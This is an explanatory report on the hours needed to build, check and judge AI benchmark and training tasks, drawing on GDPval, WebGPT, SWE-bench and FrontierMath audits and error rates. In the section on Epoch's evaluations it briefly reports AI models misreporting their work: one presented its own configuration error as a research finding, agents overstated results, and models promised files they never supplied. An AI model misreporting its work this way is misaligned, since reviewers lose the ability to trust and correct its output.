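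The data company Mercor has published some of the best evidence on how long blind solves take. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 480 tasks based on the work of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. For 96 of these, experts who had neither written nor reviewed the task did it from scratch.

The blind solves took an average of 1.37 hours each. The task writers had estimated 1.70 hours, about 24% too high (the paper reports 33%, which doesn't match its own figures). The solves took about 130 hours in total and revealed a minor problem with the instruction, rubric or accompanying data in 10% of the tasks, or roughly one problem for every 14 hours of solving.

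Solving these tasks again revealed problems that several rounds of review had missed. The team then applied the fixes to the rest of the dataset. This works well for a fault that many tasks share, such as an ambiguous request for a rounded number, but not for a mistake found in only one task.

Vidgen and colleagues don't report how many hours it took to build the tasks, but the labour was clearly substantial. Each task belongs to one of 33 simulated projects, or "worlds", which have an average of 166 files and 14.5 tasks each. To create a world, a team of professionals acted out a client project for 5 to 10 days, writing the emails, spreadsheets and slides that it would have produced. If they worked eight-hour days, each team member spent about 3 to 5.5 hours per task on the world before anyone wrote the task itself. Solving all 480 tasks again would have taken about 660 hours, less than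 half of what a single team member per world spent on this preparation. A blind solve adds relatively little labour when the environment takes this long to build.

Blind solves cost much more when people fail. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, timed skilled professionals on software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) draws on more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shorter tasks, but in only 286 of 558 at the longer ones, which came from the HCAST and RE-Bench collections.

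If the shorter tasks took a negligible amount of time, an attempt at a longer task averaged about 4.5 hours. Only 51% of those attempts succeeded, so each success took about 8.8 hours:

$$\text{hours per success} = \frac{\text{hours per attempt}}{\text{success rate}}$$

METR often timed several people on one task, but it did so to measure how long the tasks took, so its data aren't a record of quality control. Still, a supplier that wanted an independent success on every task of this difficulty would need about two attempts per task. The professionals had an average of about five years in relevant work, so the low success rate wasn't due to inexperience. METR had no human times for 21 of its 169 tasks and used researchers' estimates instead.

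Some projects ask people to solve tasks again for another reason, to show that the tasks are hard. In GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions, two other experts answered each question, and then three skilled people from other fields tried it. The non-experts could use the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average, but got only 34% right, compared with 65% for the experts. Together, the three non-experts spent over an hour and a half on each question, mainly to show that a search engine wasn't enough. A laboratory that buys training tasks can now save most of those hours by running its own model on the tasks to measure their difficulty.

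### Five reviewers, but no timesheet

Some projects describe their checks in detail but don't record how long the checks took. One example is *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of 302 research tasks on the web. A language model drafted most of the instructions, and a person then carried out each task on screen, highlighting the evidence for every answer. Each task took the person 1 to 2 hours and cost $50.

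Two teams of two reviewers then checked the recording without seeing each other's comments. The annotator revised it, usually no more than twice, and a fifth reviewer made the final check. A $20 bonus, split between the teams, was meant to discourage lazy reviewing, and the team that gave the more useful feedback received 80% of it. The bonus alone added 40% to the cost of annotation.

Five people checked each recording, so their combined labour would match a 90-minute annotation if each spent only 18 minutes. They were instructed to follow the logic of the search, make sure that the annotator had highlighted the evidence, confirm any calculations, and open the original web pages if the recording left room for doubt. The average task has about 270 recorded steps, and reviewers had to look again after each revision. The verification ratio was therefore probably above 1.

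Even this process missed some mistakes. One of VeriWeb's published examples gives 1906 as the year the *Lusitania* sank, but the ship was launched that year and sank in 1915. The error doesn't affect the final answer, which concerns a Swedish warship that sank in 1628, but an automatic grader that scored each subtask would penalise a model for giving the correct date.

Replacing the reviewers with quick blind solves would be hard. VeriWeb gave five other people 12 minutes per task, and they didn't fully complete any of the 50 tasks they attempted. Someone starting from scratch would probably need most of the original 1 to 2 hours.

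*SpreadsheetBench 2* reports more than 1,500 hours of expert annotation for its 321 tasks, or about 4.7 hours each. It doesn't divide the total between authors and reviewers, but the procedure suggests that reviewing took a lot of time relative to authoring. Two reviewers first attempted each task with only the instruction and the unfinished workbook, and then inspected the author's solution. Of the tasks that were kept, 70% passed in the first round, 25% in the second and 5% in the third, an average of 1.35 rounds, or 2.7 individual reviews, per task. If each review took at least 40% as long as the author's work, checking would have more than doubled the labour.

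The total also leaves out further quality checks by the researchers and their suppliers. About 80 of roughly 400 candidate tasks (20%) did not make it into the benchmark.

The time spent per released task ranged from about 2 hours for filling in a simple template to nearly 16 for a chart, with about 4 for a financial model and 5 for a workbook with planted errors. One likely reason is that experts had to write rubrics for the charts, because two good charts can look quite different, whereas software can compare two workbooks cell by cell. The rubric for a single valuation chart has 24 criteria. The benchmark includes only 24 chart tasks, so a few difficult ones could also have raised the average.

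Approval rules also affect the hours. In *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 20 experts wrote 138 tasks, and a separate panel of four had to approve each task unanimously. If each panel member wrongly objected to 5% of good tasks, independently of the others, about 19% of good tasks would go back for unnecessary revision. Requiring unanimity helps catch mistakes, but the task's writer and all four reviewers have to spend time on every false alarm.

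A project can also reject most submissions instead of revising them repeatedly. *SkillsBench* (2026), which tests how much packaged instructions called skills help AI agents, received 400 task submissions from 142 contributors and accepted 87 (22%), so contributors wrote about 4.6 tasks for each one accepted. Not every rejected task was wrong, since tasks also had to be realistic and much easier with the right skill. But if the contributors had been professionals paid by the hour, the rejected tasks would have cost far more than most reviews.

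### When the grader takes longer than the task

For tasks with complicated results, building a reliable grader can take longer than doing the work. For *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built 110 tasks in which an agent researches a subject and makes a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. One asks for a presentation on the history of video games for 12-year-olds, with a citation in the lower left of each content slide and a picture on the right. The team estimates that creating a task took 9 to 18 hours of expert work, while doing one would take a person about 3 hours, based on editing logs.

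Much of this went into the program that scores the results, which makes an average of about 25 checks per task. Somebody first did the task by hand to produce a model answer. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, then drafted the scoring program, and its draft always had mistakes or missing steps. The person who had made the model answer corrected the draft until it scored that answer properly, and another person reviewed the program. Finally, the team ran the program on work by an AI agent and looked for scoring errors.

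The finished programs' judgements still differed from an expert's in 18 of 100 sampled cases. Some criteria were open to interpretation, such as whether a picture suited the topic, but 18% is a much higher error rate than most people would accept in an answer key.

How to calculate a verification ratio here is unclear because testing and correcting a scoring program is verification, but the program is also part of what the team set out to produce. Gill and colleagues don't separate the two. A blind solve of every task would have added 3 hours to the 9 to 18 already spent on each, or 0.17 to 0.33 hours per hour of existing work. The team decided against it because it would have cost about $5,000.

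Difficult programming tasks can take even longer. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) cites a figure of more than 40 hours per task for FrontierCode, a benchmark written by software maintainers. It contrasts this with CropChat, its own set of 242 programming tasks that AI models built from real coding sessions.

CropChat gives an unusually detailed breakdown of effort, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) instead of hours. Checks and the revisions they triggered used 69% of the tokens, or about 2.2 for every token used on the rest of construction. The largest part, 42%, was used to have models attempt the tasks blind, review those attempts and make revisions. Another 19% was used to write deliberately broken programs and improve the tests that should have caught them. After these checks, 72% of the candidates became finished tasks.

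If the revisions that followed the blind attempts counted as production, the ratio would fall from 2.2 to 1.2. Tokens don't convert directly into human hours, since a model may use many on something a person sees at a glance. But when checking was cheap, the team chose to do more of it than any project here that recorded human hours for both stages. This suggests expert projects may stop at a ratio below 1 partly because they can't afford more checking.

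### How reliable the hours are

Few of these figures seem to have been measured directly. Every stage total in the AgentHorizon record is exactly 850 times a round number, which suggests that Turing multiplied typical times instead of adding up timesheets. Li and colleagues give approximate averages for ORCA. The experts in APEX-Agents overestimated how long their own tasks would take. If task authors also overestimated their writing time, the reported verification ratio would be too low.

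Turing also supplied the labour whose hours it reported. A supplier that charges by the hour has a reason to report more hours, but it isn't obvious whether this would inflate production or review more. Researchers' own time probably matters more, because it rarely appears in these totals and much of it goes into checking. For AgentHorizon's ratio to reach 1, the researchers would have had to spend about 720 hours checking the data, or 18 weeks of one person's full-time work, which is a lot but possible for a team of ten.

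Benchmarks probably get more checking than ordinary training data. They are usually small and public, and a few wrong answers can change the ranking of models and embarrass the developers. A buyer of 10,000 training tasks can tolerate more mistakes and may check only a sample. Graders used in training could get more checking than benchmark graders, though, because gaps in a grader do more damage in training.

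All five ratios of checking time to building time that can be calculated from human hours are below 1. The lowest are from MedCTA and LexPilot, where experts mostly read finished work, and the highest are from ORCA and AgentHorizon, where reviewers tested each task or checked it in several stages. The ratio was most likely to exceed 1 in projects where several people redid or closely followed each task, but those projects didn't publish the hours needed to calculate it.

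| Project | Production hours per item | Verification hours per item | Ratio | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues: recorded computer tasks | 4.00 | 3.15 | 0.79 | 62% of successes, 100% of failures |
| Li and colleagues: short code translations | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.75 | – |
| Li and colleagues: whole-project translations | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | – |
| *LexPilot*: requests for legal advice | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.38 | – |
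| *MedCTA*: medical tool use | 236 for the whole project | 85 for the whole project | 0.36 | – |
| *VeriWeb*: web research | 1–2 | five reviewers, hours unknown | probably above 1 | – |
| *SpreadsheetBench 2*: business spreadsheets | 4.7, possibly including review | two reviewers, hours unknown | – | 80% |
| Vidgen and colleagues: professional services | – | 1.37 for a blind solve of one task in five, plus reviews | – | – |
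| Gill and colleagues: research and documents | 9–18, including review | – | – | – |
| *SkillsBench*: tasks for agents with skills | – | – | – | 22% |

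## Records of the time it takes to judge model outputs

The hours in the previous section went mostly into checking what people had made. Judging a model's work takes additional time, and must be repeated for every new attempt and every new model. The fullest public record of this time comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and asked experts to compare models' work with a professional's.

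Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, which is a professional's finished answer. The deliverables include slide decks, spreadsheets, design files and audio. The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience and based them on work from their own jobs.

Every task then went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked that it met the project's requirements, someone from the same occupation confirmed that a colleague could complete it with the materials provided, and a third reviewer sent it back to its author until it was good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues don't give hours for these reviews. The average task takes a professional 8.6 hours, so five reviews would have to average about 1.7 hours each to take as long as the task itself.

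Experts judged the models on 220 of the tasks, which OpenAI has published. An expert in the relevant occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking. The experts could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

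On these 220 tasks, a professional took an average of 404 minutes ($361) to do the work, and an expert took 109 minutes ($86) to assess a model's attempt. Both costs are based on median US wages for the occupation, so hiring people this experienced would probably cost more. One judgement takes 27% as long as doing the task, so about four judgements per task double the labour.

Software recorded the 109 minutes of judging, so that figure is more reliable than the 404 minutes of work, which the professionals reported themselves and other experts reviewed and corrected. Another table in the same paper gives a mean of 9.49 hours (569 minutes) of work for the same 220 tasks, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The difference totals about 600 hours across the tasks, and the longest task takes 100 hours, so different estimates for a few very long tasks could account for it. If the work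 takes 569 minutes, one judgement takes 19% as long.

### When reviewing a model's work saves time

Patwardhan and colleagues used these times to work out whether a professional would save time by trying a model first. In their simplest scenario, the model makes one attempt and the professional reviews it. If it isn't good enough, the professional does the whole task without it:

$$\text{expected time} = M + R + (1 - w) \times H$$

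*M* is the model's working time, *R* is the review time, *H* is the time the professional would need to do the task, and *w* is the model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which experts preferred its work to the professional's. Dividing *H* by the expected time gives the speed-up. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% and worked about 90 times as fast as a person, or 4.5 minutes per task. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, so the speed-up is 404/360, or 1.12. The same calculation for the four OpenAI models gives:

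| Model | Win rate | Model's time (minutes) | Review (minutes) | Expected redoing (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 1.2 | 109 | 354 | 464 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 2.2 | 109 | 286 | 398 | 1.02 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 2.5 | 109 | 262 | 373 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 4.5 | 109 | 246 | 360 | 1.12 |

GPT-4o finished its work more than 300 times as fast as a person, but using it would still have slowed a professional down, because they ended up doing the task themselves after seven out of eight reviews.

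The model saves time only if the redoing it prevents takes longer than the review:

$$w \times H > M + R$$

If the model's time is negligible, the break-even win rate is *R/H*, or 109/404, which is about 27%. It drops to 19% if the average task actually takes 9.49 hours. Retrying after a failure doesn't change the break-even point, because each attempt requires another review and has the same chance of success. Retrying only magnifies the gain or loss. With unlimited attempts, GPT-5's speed-up rises to 1.39 and GPT-4o's falls to 0.46.

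These speed-ups are probably a little too high, because the published figures match a calculation from averages, which treats the win rate as the same for long and short tasks. Models won most often on tasks of up to two hours and less often as tasks got longer, so people would have to redo a larger share of the long tasks. If half the tasks took 2 hours and had a 50% win rate, and the other half took about 11.5 hours and had a 28% win rate, the averages would be the same as GPT-5's, but the speed-up would be 1.03 instead of 1.12.

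The standard for accepting the model's work matters more. The formula counts anything worse than the professional's version as rejected, although plenty of worse work is still usable. When other experts re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% bad or catastrophic. Most of the others were acceptable but weaker than the professional's work, and in 23% of cases the second expert thought the model's version was better. If those proportions held for every attempt that GPT-5 didn't win, only about 18% of its attempts would be unusable. A professional who accepted everything usable would then need about 185 minutes per task, for a speed-up of 2.2. But about 3% of the losses were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, and the formula doesn't include the consequences of missing one.

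People also don't have to start again when a model's output is flawed, because they can repair it. Review takes 27% of the time the whole task would take without the model, so even if every attempt needed repair, using the model would save time as long as the repairs took less than the remaining 73%.

### How far models have moved since 2025

GDPval's published scores are from 2025, and all the models in the table are now old. OpenAI has moved to an internal follow-up, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than GPT-6 Astra. That gain can't simply be added to the old win rates, because GDPval v2 is a different and harder test.

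OpenAI's figures on its own research work are easier to compare with the break-even rate. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, in March 2026 agents completed 13% of assignments that would take a person four to eight hours, and in October they completed 35%. The average GDPval task, at 6.7 hours, is in that range. If reviewing an assignment took 27% as long as doing it, agents would have wasted researchers' time in March and saved a little by October. This is only a rough guide, because completing an assignment without human help is different from beating a professional in a blind comparison. TechRadar also reports that the agents often need close supervision, because work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

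The model's working time has grown too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* estimates that the model takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. If the professional had to wait, adding this to GDPval's review time would raise the break-even win rate to 37%. Most people would do something else in the meantime, so review still accounts for most of the human labour.

### What the same judging would cost as training feedback

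A training team needs many more judgements than someone using a model at work, who needs only one judgement of one attempt. For GDPval's main results, Patwardhan and colleagues took three samples of each model's work on each task and had three experts grade each sample, for a total of nine comparisons per task and model. They report that a comparison took over an hour on average, so nine took at least 9 hours, and would take 16 hours at 109 minutes each. A professional takes less than 7 hours to do the task itself, so judging one model's work on it takes between 1.3 and 2.4 times as long as doing it.

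The range is wide because the 109 minutes covers only an expert's first grading of a task, when the expert has to read the request, go through the reference files (as many as 38 for one task) and work out what a good answer would contain. Most of that understanding carries over to the next sample. If an expert's three gradings of a task averaged 65 minutes and the first took 109, the other two averaged about 43 minutes.

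A team can therefore save a lot of time by giving several samples to the same expert. At these speeds, one person could make all nine comparisons in about 7.5 hours, whereas nine people making one each would need more than 16 hours between them. But the result then depends on one person's opinion, and experts often disagree. Pairs of GDPval graders agreed 71% of the time, with cases where only one of them called a tie counting as half an agreement.

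If there is a right answer to each comparison, ties are ignored and people err independently, an individual accuracy of *a* produces agreement of:

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Agreement of 71% then implies individual accuracy of about 82%, and a majority vote of three experts would be right about 92% of the time. Asking the third expert only to settle disagreements would reduce nine comparisons to about seven. Some of the disagreement is surely a matter of taste, since the experts also judged style and layout, and adding graders would not resolve it.

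Making nine comparisons for each of seven models on each of 220 tasks requires 13,860 comparisons, which would take nearly 14,000 hours even at one hour each. Professionals would need about 1,500 hours to do all the tasks once. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of grading is expensive and offer an automatic grader as a cheaper but less reliable alternative.

OpenAI spent these hours measuring models. Training would need comparisons on far more than 220 tasks, and many of those comparisons would become less useful when the next model arrived. A large laboratory could still use human judges at this rate, since 16,000 comparisons at an hour each would take eight people about a year. Human judging becomes impractical when a person has to score every rollout, as in the earlier example of 64 attempts at one task.

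### Ten minutes to compare two answers

The figure of 16,000 comparisons comes from *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an earlier OpenAI project with much shorter tasks. The researchers trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, following links and quoting passages as references. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the answers were about a paragraph long.

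Contractors used the same text-based browser as the model to produce 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each. They also compared 21,548 pairs of the model's answers, at about 10 minutes per pair. That comes to about 1,550 hours of demonstrating and 3,600 hours of judging. About 16,000 of the comparisons were used to train the reward model, and the rest were for evaluation.

The extra judging was worthwhile. When the reward model picked the best of 64 answers from the largest model, contractors preferred that answer to a single attempt by a model trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time. The selected answers also beat the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, which would be hard to achieve by imitation alone.

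Comparing two answers took two-thirds as long as a demonstration, even though the contractors didn't have to search for anything. The full procedure had seven steps. A contractor first decided whether the question made sense, then read one answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked each claim for relevance and for how well the references supported it. The contractor then did the same for the other answer, compared the two on several criteria, and gave an overall rating.

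For most of the project, contractors had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons and could give just an overall rating in the rest. The 10-minute average therefore probably understates how long a full check would take.

Nakano and colleagues also made judging easier by telling contractors to assess only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. They thought that requiring independent research into whether claims were true would have been difficult and subjective. This saves a lot of time, but a false claim can pass if the model finds a respectable source that repeats it. A reward model trained on such judgements learns to score well-supported answers highly, whether or not they are true.

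Training used only the overall rating from each detailed check, with "much better" and "better" merged, so ten minutes of reading produced only a judgement that the first answer was better, the second was better, or they were equal. The team also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy.

Quality control also took time. Prospective contractors did a paid trial of a few hours, and researchers checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons for every labeller to repeat, which would take each person about 17 hours. Labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, almost the same rate as in GDPval. This suggests that experts don't agree more on longer, more complicated work even when they spend an hour or more on each judgement, although the two projects asked quite different questions.

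### Hand-grading real work in 2026

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes testing models on tasks taken from Epoch AI's regular work, including designing graphics and planning research projects. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the first round included 11 tasks and six models. Graders scored the results against rubrics that list what Epoch would expect from an employee.

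The best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because Epoch would reject or revise every piece of work at that level, and a person would still have to find and fix each mistake. In GDPval's formula, a model that scores 65% on a rubric could still have a win rate of zero. Any saving would then depend on how quickly someone could repair the work.

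A second round followed in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's general capabilities index.

Hong and colleagues say that this kind of evaluation takes more work than most standard benchmarks. Six models each doing 11 tasks produce 66 pieces of work. At GDPval's grading speeds, grading each piece once would take about 60 hours if the same person graded all six models' work on a task, and 120 hours if a different person graded each piece.

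Familiarity with a task can make judging much faster. In an earlier trial, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher picked three tasks that people had done at Epoch, mostly from his own work, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get models to do it. He already knew what a good result looked like, so he didn't have to spend the first hour or so finding out. Outside experts hired to produce training data rarely have this advantage.

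### Why some faults take longer to find

Two failures from Epoch's first round show how much the time needed to judge an output can vary. Asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded with information to communicate well, which a designer can see at a glance. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A grader who read only the conclusions might well have believed it, because finding the mistake meant looking at how the experiment had been set up.

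Judging research can take much of the work of doing it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently developed. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, but the agents overstated their results in their reports. The evaluators could run the technique and measure the improvement, which takes computing time but little human labour. Most research questions have no such measure, so someone has to go through the code and data instead.

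Software often comes with tests that can be used to judge a model's output. METR's *Research Update* (2025) evaluated an agent's solutions to 18 software issues, both by running the original programmers' tests and by manual review with a rubric. The issues had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. Running the tests takes almost no labour once they exist, but METR had to choose issues that came with them, and manual review can consider qualities that the tests don't cover.

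The time also depends on what the judge has to produce. GDPval's experts needed less than two hours to say which deliverable was better and why, while annotators in the NVIDIA project described earlier spent 5 to 20 hours on one attempt, labelling every step to find where the agent went wrong.

Good work can take longer to judge than bad work. GDPval's graders found that Gemini and Grok often promised files they didn't provide, and an expert can notice a missing file within a minute. A careful grader can reject a financial model after finding one serious error, but has to check all of it before approving it. Review times measured on weak AI models may therefore underestimate the time needed to review the work of stronger ones.

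Even if review times stayed the same, they would limit how much labour better models could save. If a model's work were always better than the professional's, none of it would need redoing, but reviewing each attempt would still take 109 minutes. Since the professional takes 404 minutes to do the task, the speed-up could never exceed 404/109, or about 3.7. To save more than that, people would have to check less of the work or find a faster way to check it.

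## Audits of expert data: what light checking lets through

To find out how many mistakes a project's checking missed, somebody has to check the finished data again, because time records show only how long the checking took. Several groups have done this for well-known benchmarks that experts wrote or screened, and they typically found faults in roughly 15% to 40% of the items.

### Five minutes per question

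Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews, and the organisers and their best reviewers then picked the final set.

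According to the instructions, a review would take about three to five minutes. Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. They therefore mostly judged whether a question was clear, difficult and suitable for automatic grading, and a well-written question with a wrong answer could easily pass.

An earlier stage raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Before human review, software tested each question on several leading models and rejected it if they could answer it. A question with a wrong key nearly always passes this test, because the software marks a model's correct answer as wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human review. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong key and nearly all of those got through, they would make up about 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%. The real share is unknown,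 and many attempts were probably revisions of the same question. But anyone who keeps only the tasks that models fail, including suppliers of training data, will collect faulty tasks along with hard ones.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, checked HLE's chemistry and biology questions against published literature, using human reviewers and AI. It concluded that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

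The organisers' own estimates are lower. They had experts check 200 questions, removed or revised others with similar problems, and then had experts check a new sample of 200. From this they estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may come from how the two groups counted. The organisers used several reviewers and let question writers defend their answers. If they had flagged every question on which at least one expert dissented, their 18% would have been 25%.

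In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) from the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, and the team ran leading models eight times on each question. The team's own experts made the final decisions. Only 668 questions (27%) passed unchanged. The team revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689.

The team revised 46% of the questions, but many revisions only fixed formatting or the explanation behind a correct answer, so the share found to have errors is smaller. The models' scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 percentage points on text questions where the team had changed the problem or the answer, and by 10 points on all text questions. The unchanged questions shouldn't have contributed to the rise, so the changed ones must make up about 10/38, or 26%, of text questions. Most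 of the other models' scores give nearly the same figure. Some of the changes to problems and answers only fixed formatting, but when the team found a fault in an answer, the answer was usually wrong.

The higher scores don't prove that the revisions were right. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when deciding what to revise. If several models shared a misconception, the team could have replaced a correct answer with the wrong one those models gave.

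### When the auditors disagree

Some of the errors are debatable. One HLE question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the larger model should accept the draft if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than 100%, because different calculations on the graphics chip round numbers differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, as the theory predicts. An engineer who had run the comparison might well defend the original answer.

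*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports how often this kind of disagreement happens. Physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions on which the grader had rejected a model's answer, and decided whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault. The questions came from four benchmarks, including the physics part of HLE. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56 (29%).

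In 34 of the 56 cases, neither student blamed the model; one blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader. They disagreed about whether the model was at fault on only 22 questions, or 11%. The students also had an AI-written preliminary review, which may have led them to agree more often.

More reviewers can help when the relevant knowledge is rare. Phan and colleagues report cases where only one reviewer knew of something essential to confirming an answer, such as a decades-old paper. But some HLE questions rely on a contributor's own experiments, and a second expert can do little to check those without repeating them.

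### Faults that three reviewers missed

SWE-bench tests whether AI can fix real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a problem description with the tests that programmers wrote for their own fix. A different fix that works equally well may fail those tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three of them separately rated each task on whether the description gave enough information and whether the tests were fair. OpenAI rejected a task if any of the three found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified.

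The rule was deliberately strict. If each developer wrongly objected to 10% of good tasks, independently of the others, OpenAI would have lost 27% of the good tasks. It could accept this loss because the tasks came from existing software projects, but the same loss would be very expensive for a buyer who had paid an expert for a day's work on each task.

Even so, many faulty tasks got through. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these the tests were too strict, in 26 they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the other 7 had various problems. One task is to make a tool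 start reading a certain kind of note in Python code. Its tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a good solution that uses another name fails.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. Across the whole benchmark, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty. The other 362 tasks probably contain faults too, especially tests that accept wrong solutions, because a model would tend to pass those tasks and OpenAI would have had no reason to look at them.

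We can use these figures to estimate the share of faulty tasks that each original reviewer missed. If every task OpenAI rejected in 2024 really was faulty, and 16.4% of the surviving 31.7% were too, then 73.5% of the original tasks were faulty, and the three reviewers together missed about 7% of those. If they made mistakes independently, each one missed about 41%, because 0.41³ is about 0.07. Three more reviews of the same quality would have reduced the faulty share of the surviving tasks from 16% to about 1%.

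They probably would have done much less. Faults that three reviews miss tend to be hard to spot by reading, and someone who has just read the official solution can easily forget that the function could have had another name. Writing a fix without seeing the solution would have exposed the problem as soon as the tests ran. The difference may also be partly because the 2026 engineers applied a stricter standard than the 2024 screening, which let minor problems through.

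OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement and later audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, and five engineers then reviewed each one. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34% of the public tasks. A separate review by AI agents and researchers found 200. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

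The best models had passed 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that pass rate must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work, which the engineers named as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark.

### Corrections to FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, planned from early on to improve its checking, with steps that included more expert review, larger rewards for finding errors and better peer review.

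In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that 135 problems had been corrected and 12 removed as a result, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%).

The hardest problems, known as Tier 4, had about the same error rate as the rest (19 of 50, compared with 128 of 300). But Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems and only 5 of the 128 faulty easier ones. This suggests that mistakes in very hard problems are harder to repair, and so more likely to waste all the hours spent writing the problem.

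This review covered the whole benchmark, so it doesn't have the sampling problem of the SWE-bench audit. It could still have missed errors that seem right to both mathematicians and AI models.

Question writers can find some of their own mistakes. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop where contributors had to write out the solution to each of their questions, even though it played no part in grading. In several cases, this revealed a mistake and led to a corrected answer. Many contributors also revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after seeing how five models replied. A model also exposed mistakes in the human solutions for *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026), a set of physics calculations.

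### How many hours would have caught the errors

The most reliable way to catch a wrong answer would have been for another expert to solve every question. The cost of each error found this way is:

$$\text{hours per error} = \frac{\text{hours per solution}}{\text{share of items with errors} \times \text{share of those errors caught}}$$

The table assumes that a second solver would catch every error.

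| Benchmark | Items | Share faulty | Assumed hours per solution | Hours to solve all | Hours per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 2,500 | 15.4% | 1 | 2,500 | 6.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | at least 16.4% | 1 | 500 | 6.1 or less |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 42% | 8 | 2,800 | 19 |

The solving times are rough. OpenAI's developers estimated that fewer than 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take more than an hour, but the figures for HLE and FrontierMath are guesses. If the second solver caught only half the errors, each error found would take twice as much work.

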